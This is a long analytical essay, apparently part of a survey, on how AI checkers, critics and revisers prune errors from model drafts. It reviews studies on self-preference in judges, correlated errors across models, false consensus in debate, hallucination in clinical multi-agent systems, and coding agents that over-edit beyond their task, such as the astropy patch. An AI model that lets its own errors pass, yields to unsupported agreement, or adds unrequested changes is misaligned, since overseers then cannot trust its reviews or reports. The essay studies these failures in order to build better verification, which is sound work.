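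A question can also presuppose a claim from the draft. The Guadeloupe answer reports hallucinations (in the medical sense) in 52–59% of patients, but the documents give 52% for one group of patients and 59% for another. The claim splitter asks for the lower and upper ends of the range, and the Checker finds 52 in one document and 59 in another. The range may be a fair summary, but the questions presupposed that there was one. Similarly, "Which vehicles caused the corrosion?" presupposes that vehicles caused it. "What cause, if any, does the report give for the corrosion?" would allow the Checker to find none.

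A Checker that sees only questions and documents also cannot detect scope creep, because every question about a true but unwanted paragraph will get a reply that matches the draft. It will also miss any qualifier the draft leaves out, because no one writes a question about a missing statement.

Hiding the draft also doesn't help when both agents read the same faulty evidence. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), research assistants and their verifiers worked from tool output that left out important limitations. In one case, a search returned 20 documents from 1920, the assistant claimed that the archive held exactly 20, and the verifier accepted the claim. Verifiers reversed most such verdicts when they got the fuller output. A pruner should therefore have the original source, not just the excerpts or search results that the proposer collected.

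### Does hiding the draft improve checking?

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested a mild form of hiding, in which the reviewer sees the finished text but not the conversation that produced it. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviews in a fresh session had an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is not statistically significantly different from the fresh-session score. A fresh reviewer that also had the original instructions scored 23.8%, so extra context did not obviously help.

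The fresh reviewer reported about 4.5 problems per text, and 3.1 of them matched none of the errors Song had planted. Some of these may have been real faults, but a pruner that deleted everything it flagged at this rate would probably remove more good text than bad.

In a harder test, described in *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical scans and slides, then had each model judge its own answers in a fresh context. The models accepted more than 70% of their wrong answers. Jin and colleagues next hid the answer, had the model solve the problem again, and compared the two answers. This caught even fewer errors, because in 79.0% of the cases where the first answer was wrong, the second was the same or compatible with it, so the comparison passed the error.

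Their own method, MirageCheck, adds a narrower test for any answer that the judge has accepted. The model solves the problem again without seeing the first answer, to produce a rival answer, and then writes a neutral question about a visible detail that separates the two. A fresh copy of the model answers that question from the image alone, and the system checks which answer the observation supports. For the bridge, the two answers might be "two bearings" and "three bearings", and the question might be whether the photograph of the fourth bearing shows any rust.

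If an accepted answer counts as a claim that the pruner keeps, Jin and colleagues' averages imply these values of *s* and *f*:

| Method | Wrong answers caught (*s*) | Right answers rejected (*f*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge the answer with the image in view | 27% | 16% |
| Solve again with the answer hidden, then compare | 10% | 5% |
| Describe the image first, then judge the answer | 41% | 26% |
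| MirageCheck | 60% | 38% |

When the model checks an answer by solving the problem again, it accepts almost everything, because it mostly repeats itself. MirageCheck catches far more errors, but it also rejects far more right answers. At those rates, a pruner working on a draft with 20% false claims would reduce that share only to about 14%, and it would delete more than a third of the true claims.

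Images are an unfavourable case because judging a scan takes nearly the same skill as reading one. Finding a stated number in a document should be easier than answering a whole question. MARCH's narrow questions are closer to MirageCheck's test than to solving the problem again, which may be part of why they work. But hiding the draft removes only the draft's influence, not mistakes the model would make anyway.

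### Shared blind spots

In the worked example, a pruner with *s* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.1 cut a draft of 100 claims, 20 of them false, to 78 claims, 6 of them false. The table shows how a second pruner with the same rates would change that result, depending on how much its mistakes overlap with the first pruner's.

| Second pruner | False claims left | True claims left | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
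| Makes independent mistakes | 1.8 | 64.8 | 2.7% |
| Repeats the first pruner's verdict on half the claims | 3.9 | 68.4 | 5.4% |
| Makes identical mistakes | 6 | 72 | 7.7% |

An identical pruner adds expense without changing anything, while an independent one cuts the error rate by nearly two thirds but also deletes another 7.2 true claims.

Real models fall in between. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies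 and had different architectures. Upgrading both agents should therefore leave fewer errors in total, but a larger share of them may be undetectable by either agent.

The worked example depends on the chance that a second pruner misses an error that the first one missed, and these figures don't measure it. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so two models could agree on them without having much else in common. But the figures do point to a way that shared errors could go undetected. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grader marked an error as correct whenever it had made the same one. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company.

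Adding more models to a vote doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote didn't always select it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared confident errors, but it compared them on only 46 questions and the overlap was not statistically significant.

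A pruner can also treat disagreement among its judges as a warning instead of following the majority. In the cardiology study, claims that the system had accepted but on which its judges disagreed were wrong more than twelve times as often as randomly chosen claims. Sending those claims to a person is a better use of the judges than counting their votes. The same study found that a single run missed half of the hallucinations that repeated runs could detect, and it recommends three runs where missing an error would be serious. Running the same checker again can catch more errors because it misses some of them by chance. Neither repetition nor the vote among repeated replies in MARCH can help with an error that the checker makes every time.

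The overlap is greatest when one model plays both roles. Jin and colleagues had each of their six models judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each error was, every model was more likely to accept its own errors, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. A model that accepts half of the other models' errors would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

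A model may give its own work high marks because the work is better, so high marks alone do not prove bias, as *Play Favorites* (2025) points out. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by comparing each judge's ranking of its own medical answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge placed its own answer higher than the outsiders did. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the effect. Revealing which model wrote each answer changed the effect by only about 8%, and if anything reduced it. In the false-label experiment described earlier, by contrast, all ten judges favoured text labelled as their own. Labels can evidently sway a judge, but a judge may favour its own text without them, so removing the names is not enough. A pruner from a different company is probably a better precaution, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it will still share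 many of the proposer's mistakes.

### Checking at every handoff

In a longer chain of agents, the pruner's position matters too. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a chain of four agents built to answer questions about company accounts. A Researcher extracts figures from official filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios from them, a Writer turns these into a report, and a Reviewer checks the report for consistency without seeing the filings. Each agent gets only the previous one's text.

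Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the Researcher's output across 140 questions, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They then looked for the errors at each stage, using both a GPT-4o judge that had no access to the right answers and a program that compared the numbers in the text with reference figures.

| Text checked | Errors found by the GPT-4o judge | Errors found by the number matcher |
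| --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The errors become harder to find because later agents build on them. In one of Singh and Pawar's illustrations, the Researcher puts Boeing's cost of goods sold at $71.2 billion, but the true figure is $63.1 billion. Anyone with the filing can spot this. The Analyst then derives an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, and checking that percentage means finding its inputs and redoing the calculation. By the end, 23.7% of the planted errors escaped both methods, although all had been detectable at an earlier stage.

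A stronger judge would help but would still miss some errors. Of the four models besides GPT-4o tested on the Researcher's raw figures, the best, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87.0% of the errors, and the weakest, Llama-3-70B, found 51.4%. All four did better on percentages than on dollar amounts. Without the filings, a judge can only assess whether a figure is plausible, and a cost figure can be off by billions of dollars and still look plausible.

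Another experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents and compared three arrangements. One had no checks, one ran the number matcher on the final report, and one ran it at all three handoffs, attaching corrections for the next agent.

| Result | No check | One check at the end | A check at every handoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
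| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar's comparison doesn't quite support their conclusion that the timing of a check matters more than the method. The final check could only report errors, because no agent came after it to correct them. The gap between 58.4% and 16.2% therefore reflects the difference between correcting errors and only reporting them, as well as any effect of timing. A fairer test would let the final check delete or correct what it found. The fall in detection from stage to stage is better evidence for checking early, but that effect is much smaller.

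The handoff checks also had reference figures to compare against, so only 1 of their 266 interventions targeted a correct figure. A real pruner would rarely have references in such a convenient form. If a language model wrongly deleted 10% of true claims at each of three handoffs, and its mistakes were independent, it would remove about 27% of them. Frequent checking is worthwhile only if *f* is very low.

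In 87 of the 266 interventions (32.7%), the wrong value disappeared but the next agent didn't replace it with the right one. This has the same effect as a pruner's deletion, which improves precision and leaves a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar blame such gaps for the lower quality score. But the score measures internal consistency, not accuracy, so a coherent report built on a false figure can score well. Reports given the final check scored 0.28 points higher than those with no check, even though the check changed no text. Differences of that size may be due to chance, and the true drop in quality could be smaller than the 0.51 points that Singh and Pawar report.

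Most of the benefit came from the first check, which found 75.4% of the errors, compared with 76.9% for all three together. The three would have found about 89% if their misses had been independent, so this is another case of a repeated checker missing the same errors. The third check found only 10.7%, which Singh and Pawar take to mean that errors are nearly impossible to recover once they are part of a narrative. A simpler explanation is that few were left to find, since only 24.6% of the planted errors were still in the text by the Writer's stage. In the first experiment, which had no earlier corrections, the number matcher still found 65.0% of the errors in the Writer's report.

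The design also favours early checks because every planted error enters at the first stage, but later agents can add errors too. In the Boeing illustration, the Writer attributes the higher costs to supply chain disruptions, a cause that appears in neither the Researcher's figures nor the Analyst's calculations. An earlier check could not have caught that claim. A chain like this needs an early check on its starting facts and a later one on what the Writer adds, and the later pruner needs the filings that the Reviewer never had.

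## How critics and revisers reach agreement

A verifier uses a fixed rule to decide what stays in the text, while a critic and a reviser decide by reaching agreement. They may agree because of evidence or just because one of them replied confidently, and what they remove depends on that reason.

Early results looked very good. In *Good Parenting is all you need*, Kwartler, Berman and Aqrawi (2024) had seven models write a blog post about Flipfloppidy, a made-up Danish artist. A reviewing model looked for invented facts, and the writer could then revise. Each of the 49 pairings of writer and reviewer ran 100 times. After criticism, the stronger models revised their posts 85% to 100% of the time. Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker model, detected the invention only 55% of the time and corrected its text 46% of the time.

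This is weak evidence about pruning, because every post was false from the start. Kwartler and colleagues describe no posts about real artists, so a reviewer that objected to everything would have got a perfect score, and the false-alarm rate *f* is unknown. "Revised" also covers different outcomes. In one run, GPT-4 Turbo kept writing about Flipfloppidy but presented the story as fiction. In another, GPT-4o wrote about the real painter Asger Jorn, whom nobody had asked about. A pruner that could only delete would have left an empty page, which is arguably the right answer.

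### How Adversarial Review works

The review loop that Qiu and Gill built, outlined earlier, keeps arguing separate from editing. In detail, it works like this:

1. The main agent writes some code, or a plan for it. Nobody may edit this version during the argument.
2. A reviewer looks for bugs, missed edge cases and errors of logic, and ends with a verdict: approve, or needs changes.
3. A critic with the same material judges the review. It asks whether every reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any, and then agrees or disagrees.
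4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer responds with a new review, and the critic judges that. They continue until they agree, for up to five rounds.
5. The main agent edits the code to fix what the agreed review lists, and the new version goes through the same process.

The loop ends early only if the reviewer finds no flaws on the first attempt and the critic agrees immediately. Otherwise it runs until it reaches a cap.

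Freezing the draft keeps every comment attached to the same text and stops the main agent from acting on a complaint that the critic is about to refute. The stopping rule is less clearly sensible. If the reviewer reports a bug, the critic shows that it isn't real, and both then approve the code, the rules still require another edit because the two didn't agree immediately. This pressures the main agent to change code that may well be right.

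The critic revises the review, not the code. It asks whether each reported bug is real, which can remove unfounded complaints, but it also asks what the reviewer missed, which can lead to new complaints.

### Benchmark results and sampling error

Qiu and Gill compared six methods on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with hidden tests, and three of those methods on SWE-bench Verified. All runs used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main competing method, MARS (Multi-Agent Review System), has three reviewers that never see each other's reports and a fourth agent that weighs the reports before the author revises.

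| Method | Agents | LiveCodeBench (105 problems) | Hard problems solved (of 57) | SWE-bench Verified (500 issues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 | 71.6% |
| Agent criticises its own code | 1 | 77% | 35 | not run |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 | not run |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 | not run |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 | 72.6% |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 | 75.2% |

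These figures come from Qiu and Gill's results table. In one place in their text, they report 85% and 43 hard problems for MARS, but they also put Adversarial Review five points ahead of MARS, which fits 82%.

The standard error of a pass rate *p* on *n* problems is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). On LiveCodeBench, this is about 4 points for the lone agent and about 3 for Adversarial Review. If the two had worked on separate samples of problems, the 95% interval for the gap between their pass rates would be roughly −1 to 20 points on LiveCodeBench and −2 to 9 points on SWE-bench Verified.

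Because the methods attempted the same problems, two methods can be compared more precisely by counting the problems that only one of them solved. If neither method were better, each of those problems would be equally likely to have been solved by either. Qiu and Gill don't give these counts, but the percentages limit what they could be.

The LiveCodeBench rates correspond to 91 problems solved by Adversarial Review, 86 by MARS and 81 by the lone agent. Adversarial Review's lead of ten over the lone agent is significant at the 5% level only if it failed on no more than five problems that the lone agent solved. Its lead of five over MARS can't be significant at that level, and neither can MARS's lead of five over the lone agent. Even if the higher scorer solved every problem that the other did and five more, a five-to-zero split in either direction would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

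On SWE-bench Verified, Adversarial Review solved 18 more issues than the lone agent and 13 more than MARS. The 18-issue lead is statistically significant only if fewer than about 75 issues were solved by one system but not the other. For the 13-issue lead, the limit is about 37.

Agents also get different scores when they repeat the same benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single run per issue varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points. The difference between two such scores would then have a standard deviation of at least 2.1 points. Adversarial Review's 3.6-point lead over the lone agent is at most 1.7 times that standard deviation, and its 2.6-point lead over MARS is at most 1.2 times. MARS's one-point lead over the lone agent is less than half of it and could easily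 be due to chance.

Adversarial Review probably does beat a lone agent, since it did better on both benchmarks. It is unclear whether it beats MARS, or whether MARS beats no review. On SWE-bench Verified, Adversarial Review used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the lone agent, and each additional issue it solved took roughly as many tokens as 97 lone-agent attempts.

The argument between critic and reviewer helped fix a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, where clearing a chart made hidden axis labels reappear. The lone agent and MARS both restored the settings after a reset had destroyed them, in patches of 45 and 50 lines, and both patches failed the hidden tests. Under Adversarial Review, the reviewer at first made the same mistake, but the critic caught it immediately. The main agent then removed the faulty part of the reset in about 20 lines, and the patch passed. On another issue,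 the same loop expanded a patch beyond its task until it failed.

### Agreement without evidence

Qiu and Gill also tested the reviewer and critic without any editing, on 100 real code changes from the SWE-PRBench benchmark. GPT-5.2 matched their comments to those of the human reviewers, and the matches were scored by F1. Adversarial Review scored lowest, at 0.457, behind a single reviewer (0.495), MARS (0.501) and two independent reviewers (0.503). Two cases show how the argument between reviewer and critic made reviews worse.

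In one review, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three hedged concerns. The critic endorsed all of them and added a speculative bug of its own. A formatting step then turned each item into a separate comment, and the judge marked three of the five comments as fabricated. The review's F1 was 0.250.

In the other, the reviewer approved the change, and the critic objected, pointing out a real bug that Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a general argument about the file and cited no code. The critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. That review had an F1 of 0.286, while MARS, whose reviewers never argue, caught the same bug and scored 0.667.

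Qiu and Gill call this *false consensus*, meaning that the agents agree on something the evidence doesn't support. It resembles Brown and colleagues' result, where one sentence without evidence overturned judges' correct verdicts. Readers of the final review can also easily mistake false consensus for confirmation, because they see two agents that reached the same conclusion.

### Requiring evidence for disagreement

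The remedy was a change to the prompts. The critic had been able to agree or disagree, and it now had to choose one of three verdicts:

| Critic's verdict | When to use it | What the reviewer must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agree | Every reported bug is real and none is missing | Keep every reported bug unchanged |
| Disagree, with evidence | The critic can cite code that contradicts a reported bug | Revise or drop the bug |
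| Disagree, with a concern | The critic doubts a reported bug but can't cite code against it | Cite code that confirms the bug and keep it, or cite code that refutes it and drop it |

When the critic has a doubt, the reviewer now has to look for an answer in the code, and neither agent is supposed to settle the matter by sounding sure. With this change and the same number of agents, F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested.

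The new rules still let in weak findings, because the reviewer must include any missed bug that the critic adds, under any verdict, even without a citation. That would have saved the real bug that the critic gave up, but it would also have let in the critic's speculative bug in the other case. If the critic had again agreed with every hedged concern, those would have stayed too. The rules require evidence only when the agents disagree about a reported bug, whereas a pruner would need evidence for every claim it keeps.

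The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Qiu and Gill wrote the new prompts after studying failures on this benchmark and then tested them on the same 100 changes, which tends to make a fix look better than it is. They don't report the spread of the scores. If F1 had a standard deviation of 0.25 across the changes, and the methods' scores varied independently, the gain of 0.076 would be about two standard errors, and the lead of 0.030 over two independent reviewers would be less than one. The judge may also reject valid comments that the human reviewers didn't make. The run on SWE-bench Verified used the old two-verdict rules, so it remains unknown whether the evidence rule leads to better code.

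Telling agents to resist agreement doesn't always work. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026), agents proposed investment portfolios, criticised each other's and revised their own. Four agents that started with 10% to 50% of their money in cash all held 55% to 61% in cash after five rounds. Most of this convergence happened in the first revision, and even prompts that aggressively discouraged it had little effect. Shorter debates preserved more variety. No document can settle which portfolio is best, so the evidence rule may work only for tasks such as coding, where a critic has a definite source to cite.

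### What more rounds do

Longer debates produce more agreement, but not necessarily more accuracy. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) followed groups of agents that disagreed at the start. After twelve rounds of debate, 94% to 99% of the groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% when each agent reflected alone. Usually two of the three agents already held the final answer and the third adopted it, whether or not it was right.

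Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out where repeated rounds lead in a simple model. Let *r* and *h* again be the shares of wrong answers corrected and right answers broken, now in each round. If both stay constant and together don't exceed 1, accuracy moves towards

*r* / (*r* + *h*)

and each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − *r* − *h*. An agent that starts above this level gets worse with every round.

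Llama-3.1-70B's revisions on BoolQ, described earlier, had *r* = 0.35 and *h* = 0.054, which gives a level of about 87%. The model started at about 89%, so more rounds at the same rates would have lowered its accuracy towards 87%. A model with the same rates that started at 70% would have risen towards that level.

An outside check can raise the level. Suppose a set of tests accepts 90% of the changes that correct a wrong answer and 20% of those that break a right one. Then *r* falls to 0.315 and *h* to about 0.011, and the level rises to 97%. Requiring citations should help in the same way to the extent that something checks them, though in Adversarial Review only the other agent does.

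The cost of extra rounds also depends on how often the main agent has to edit. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) measured this on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks:

| Review | Accuracy | Cost per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
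| One critic, four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

Four critics in one round did almost as well as one critic over four rounds, and cost 15 cents less. The critics cost about 14 cents either way, so the saving came from the main agent, which revised once with all the comments instead of after every round. This favors freezing the draft, although the differences in accuracy are small and most of the gain came from the first doubling.

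### When agents confer instead of opposing each other

Jang and colleagues measured hallucination directly. They gave 200 items from each of three clinical tasks to four models, working alone and in three multi-agent designs. The tasks were to answer medical exam questions, to answer questions about a patient's discharge notes, and to find unsupported statements in discharge summaries. In each system, one model filled every role:

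- In the *panel*, three specialists answered separately, and a moderator kept only conclusions that at least two of them supported.
- In the *debate*, three agents read each other's answers over two rounds and updated their own, and a final agent combined them.
- In the *hierarchy*, three agents proposed answers, three more improved on them, and a final agent combined the results.

Comparing three designs with a lone agent, across four models and three tasks, gives 36 comparisons. The 95% interval for the change in hallucination excluded zero in 12 of them, compared with about two expected by chance. Hallucination fell in four of the 12, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in the other eight, with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Task scores still improved in 23 of the 36 comparisons.

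On the exam questions, GPT-5.4-mini hallucinated 15.3% of its claims when it worked alone and 13.1% in the panel. The small Llama model's rate rose from 29.7% alone to 35.1% in the debate. Expanding the systems from three agents to seven barely changed these rates.

The panel's moderator is the closest thing to a pruner in the study, because it discards points that only one specialist raised. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on the exam questions, the panel reduced the claims that a reference contradicted from 5.6% to 4.9% of the total, but the share that no reference could support or refute rose from 14.7% to 17.4%. The moderator also writes the final explanation and may add claims that no specialist made.

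Jang and colleagues then kept the other agents' answers and changed only the model that made the final decision in the hierarchy. The table gives the share of claims that a reference or the patient's records contradicted.

| Other agents | Deciding agent | Exam questions | Discharge notes | Finding unsupported statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 2.1% | 12.3% |
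| GPT-5.4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 3.1% | 1.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5.4-mini | 4.4% | 3.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | 14.8% | 12.9% | 36.3% |

Replacing the Llama model with GPT-5.4-mini in the deciding role removed at least about two thirds of these errors. But the mixed system was no better than GPT-5.4-mini alone, which had a rate of 4.2% on the exam questions. The weak Llama model also did well in the deciding role when it had good answers to combine. One strong model in either role was enough, and a weak partner added little.

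Another experiment tested whether models can use criticism at all. Jang and colleagues took a lone agent's answers in which the judge model had flagged errors, listed those errors in the prompt, and had the model that wrote each answer try again. GPT-5.4-mini cut contradicted claims on the exam questions by 53%, DeepSeek by 31% and Qwen by 19%. The Llama model did not measurably improve on any type of error. It removed most of the self-contradictions it was shown, but when only other types of error were flagged, it introduced new self-contradictions more often than the other models did.

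The four models ranked in the same order by how much they gained from this feedback and by how well they did in the multi-agent systems. Such a match would happen by chance one time in 24. The drops in errors are harder to interpret, because only answers with flagged errors went back to the models, and answers chosen for their errors tend to have fewer on a second try even without feedback. This applies to all four models, so the differences between them are better evidence than the size of any one drop.

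The results suggest that a critic is useful only if the reviser can act on its criticisms. A delete-only pruner doesn't depend on the reviser, because it removes claims directly.

However, the agents in this study conferred, and none was assigned to refute another's answer. Each agent received a debate prompt to reconsider its answer "in light of these other viewpoints", and the final agent had to resolve disagreements. The study is good evidence that discussion doesn't reliably reduce hallucination, but it doesn't test opposition.

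### False consensus in medical systems

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied multi-agent discussions in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. An auditing model followed 14,400 cases through six multi-agent designs without interfering, and recorded ten kinds of failure that the researchers had identified from earlier logs.

Agents made unsupported observations about the text or image in 16.63% of cases. In one, an agent chose the right answer about a pathology image but mistook the specimen label for a surgical clamp. The other agents adopted this description, and the group unanimously agreed on a wrong answer. In 98.42% of cases, at least one discussion step repeated an initial view without re-examining the evidence. An initial view may be right, but this figure means that a second agent's agreement was seldom an independent check.

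Agents can also agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. In one case, three specialists chose the same option using conflicting rules for staging cancer, and the agent that combined their views attributed the conflict to terminology. The combining agents relied on a specialist's role instead of the evidence in 28.76% of cases, and they overruled a correct minority in 5.11%.

These failures were more common in later rounds. The share of syntheses that relied on a specialist's role rose from 35.30% in the first round to 63.23% in the second and 68.75% in the third. The share that ignored contradictions rose from 3.39% to 53.23% and then 69.79%. Part of this increase is probably because hard cases are more likely to need a third round.

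The auditor also makes mistakes. Zhu and colleagues had doctors check 200 cases where it had reported a failure and 200 where it had not. The doctors rejected 48 of the reported failures and found six failures among the other 200 cases, so perhaps a quarter of the reported failures aren't real. These errors matter little for the pattern across rounds, but they make the individual percentages rough.

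### Do the gains survive an equal budget?

A lone agent might match a team if it could use as many tokens. Qiu and Gill's team used 4.5 times as many tokens as their lone agent, so part of the team's gain may come from extra computation rather than from the argument between agents.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested a single-agent design and five multi-agent designs on questions that required combining several facts. Every design had the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends reasoning before it answers. The strongest multi-agent design was a debate, in which two agents answered separately and criticised each other before a third agent chose the final answer. In the sequential design, each agent solved one step and passed on its result. The table shows accuracy averaged over four models and two sets of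 questions.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Debate | Sequential team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 37.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 38.9% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 38.6% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

Debate beat the single agent only at a budget of 100 tokens, where the models hardly reasoned. At larger budgets, the single agent did slightly better on average and used less of its budget.

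Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If *Y* is the right answer, *C* is everything the lone agent can read, and *M* is the messages that agents write from *C*, then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The theorem is about what an ideal reader could learn, and real models overlook things. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones, the sequential team beat the lone agent. At 30%, the lone agent was still ahead.

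The inequality isn't an argument against a pruner that reads the source itself, because it doesn't depend on messages. But the inequality does mean that when both agents have the same source, the second adds only another reading, with no new information. One agent might produce an equally good reading with the same compute. Tran and Kiela measured only the accuracy of short answers, so their results don't show which arrangement leaves fewer unsupported claims in a long text.

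Other comparisons have mostly had similar results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team of agents had beaten a single attempt by one agent. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared when the lone agent could answer several times and combine its answers, usually by a vote. Six of the nine studies were designed to test multi-agent claims sceptically, so the nine aren't a representative sample of the literature.

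In a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, five agents debating for three rounds got 56.7% of questions right using about 19,600 tokens, while a vote over 16 separate answers got 58.1% right using about 14,000. The difference in accuracy is too small to show which method is better. However, the debating agents all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Someone who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore accept many more wrong answers from the debate.

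Refinement by one agent also has this problem. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found that, in small models, two methods in which a model criticises and revises its own work did worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of one model did better correcting themselves in isolation than debating without guidance, partly because the debating copies conformed. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tested a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. The team used two to three times the computation of a single agent but only matched its score of 73.9%.

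Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026), in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, compared Hydra Reviewer, a code review system with 18 specialist agents, to a single agent whose prompt merged the specialists' instructions. Both used GPT-4o-mini on 328 changes to Java code. Judge models rated 55.8% of the single agent's reviews as fully accurate and 48.6% of Hydra's. The single agent used 1,610 tokens per review, and Hydra used 47,222. In a second comparison, between systems that could use tools, the multi-agent team's reviews were more often fully accurate than the single agent's (74.9% against 63.6%), but fewer of them asked for a concrete improvement (79.6% against 97.8%). Both teams divided the work between specialists, so these results provide little evidence about agents that dispute each other's findings.

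A majority vote isn't possible for tasks such as writing summaries or patches, because no two outputs are likely to be identical. For these tasks, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing a team with several independent attempts and one final call that reads them all and selects or combines them. For Adversarial Review, that would mean giving a lone agent enough tokens to write about four patches and then choose between them.

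Communication can still help when the agents hold different evidence, when they make different mistakes, or when an outside check accepts good changes more readily than bad ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested the case of different evidence with five agents choosing between four candidates. All five saw some facts that favoured a wrong candidate, while the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. After debating, the agents chose the right candidate 18.2% of the time, which was better than a vote among agents with the same partial views but below the 25% expected from random choice. One agent that read all the facts was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

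## Scope creep when critics suggest additions

A critic can make a text worse by prompting additions that are accurate but outside the original request. Suppose the critic of the bridge summary asks how the city will pay for the repairs, and the proposer adds a paragraph from the council's published budget. Every figure is right, so a fact-checker would find no errors. A checker would have to compare the paragraph with the original request to see that it doesn't belong.

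Checking output against a request is harder than checking it against sources, because requests rarely list everything they require. Someone who asks a programmer to rename a function wants every call to it updated, even if the request doesn't mention the calls. A scope pruner therefore has to judge whether the task needs an addition, not just whether the request mentions it. Most of the evidence comes from coding, where tests offer a rough way to check whether an addition is needed.

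### The astropy case

Qiu and Gill's review loop solved more issues overall than a lone agent but spoiled at least one patch. That patch was for issue 14182 in the astronomy library astropy, which asks for a `header_rows` option when writing tables in reStructuredText, a plain-text format. Working alone, the agent passed the option through the two methods that needed it. Its 24-line patch passed the hidden tests.

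With the review loop, the main agent first wrote a plan. The reviewer asked, "what if the user calls read() separately?", and the critic did not reject the question as out of scope. The main agent then wrote code to handle that case. Its 32-line patch included `header_rows`, but it also added a `read()` method and removed an existing variable, `start_line`. The patch failed the hidden tests, and Qiu and Gill don't establish which of the extra changes caused the failure.

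The instructions partly explain why nobody objected. They told the main agent to fix exactly the issue described and not to add features. But they told the reviewer to assess clarity, consistency, feasibility, architecture, best practices, correctness, security and testability, not scope. They also required every reviewer and critic to receive the draft, the project's documentation and related code, and any earlier reviews. They didn't mention the text of the issue, though the main agent may have passed it on. In the competing MARS system, reviewers did receive the issue and had to check for unrelated additions, but Qiu and Gill don't describe its patch for this issue.

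The reviewer and critic had also approved a plan that included `read()`, so a later reviewer comparing the code with the plan would have had little reason to question the addition.

The case is less clear-cut than Qiu and Gill suggest, though. Astropy's developers fixed the issue by removing the same variable and adding a `read()` method, which uses the number of header rows to work out where the data begin. The reviewer may have asked a good question that the agent answered badly. A pruner that deleted everything not named in the issue would have cut `read()` from the developers' fix as well as the agent's patch.

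### Measuring unneeded edits by removal

A more systematic way to find unneeded edits is to take them out and see what breaks. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, apply this to patches that already pass their tests:

1. Split the patch into units. A unit is a block of neighbouring changed lines in one file, and a new file counts as one unit.
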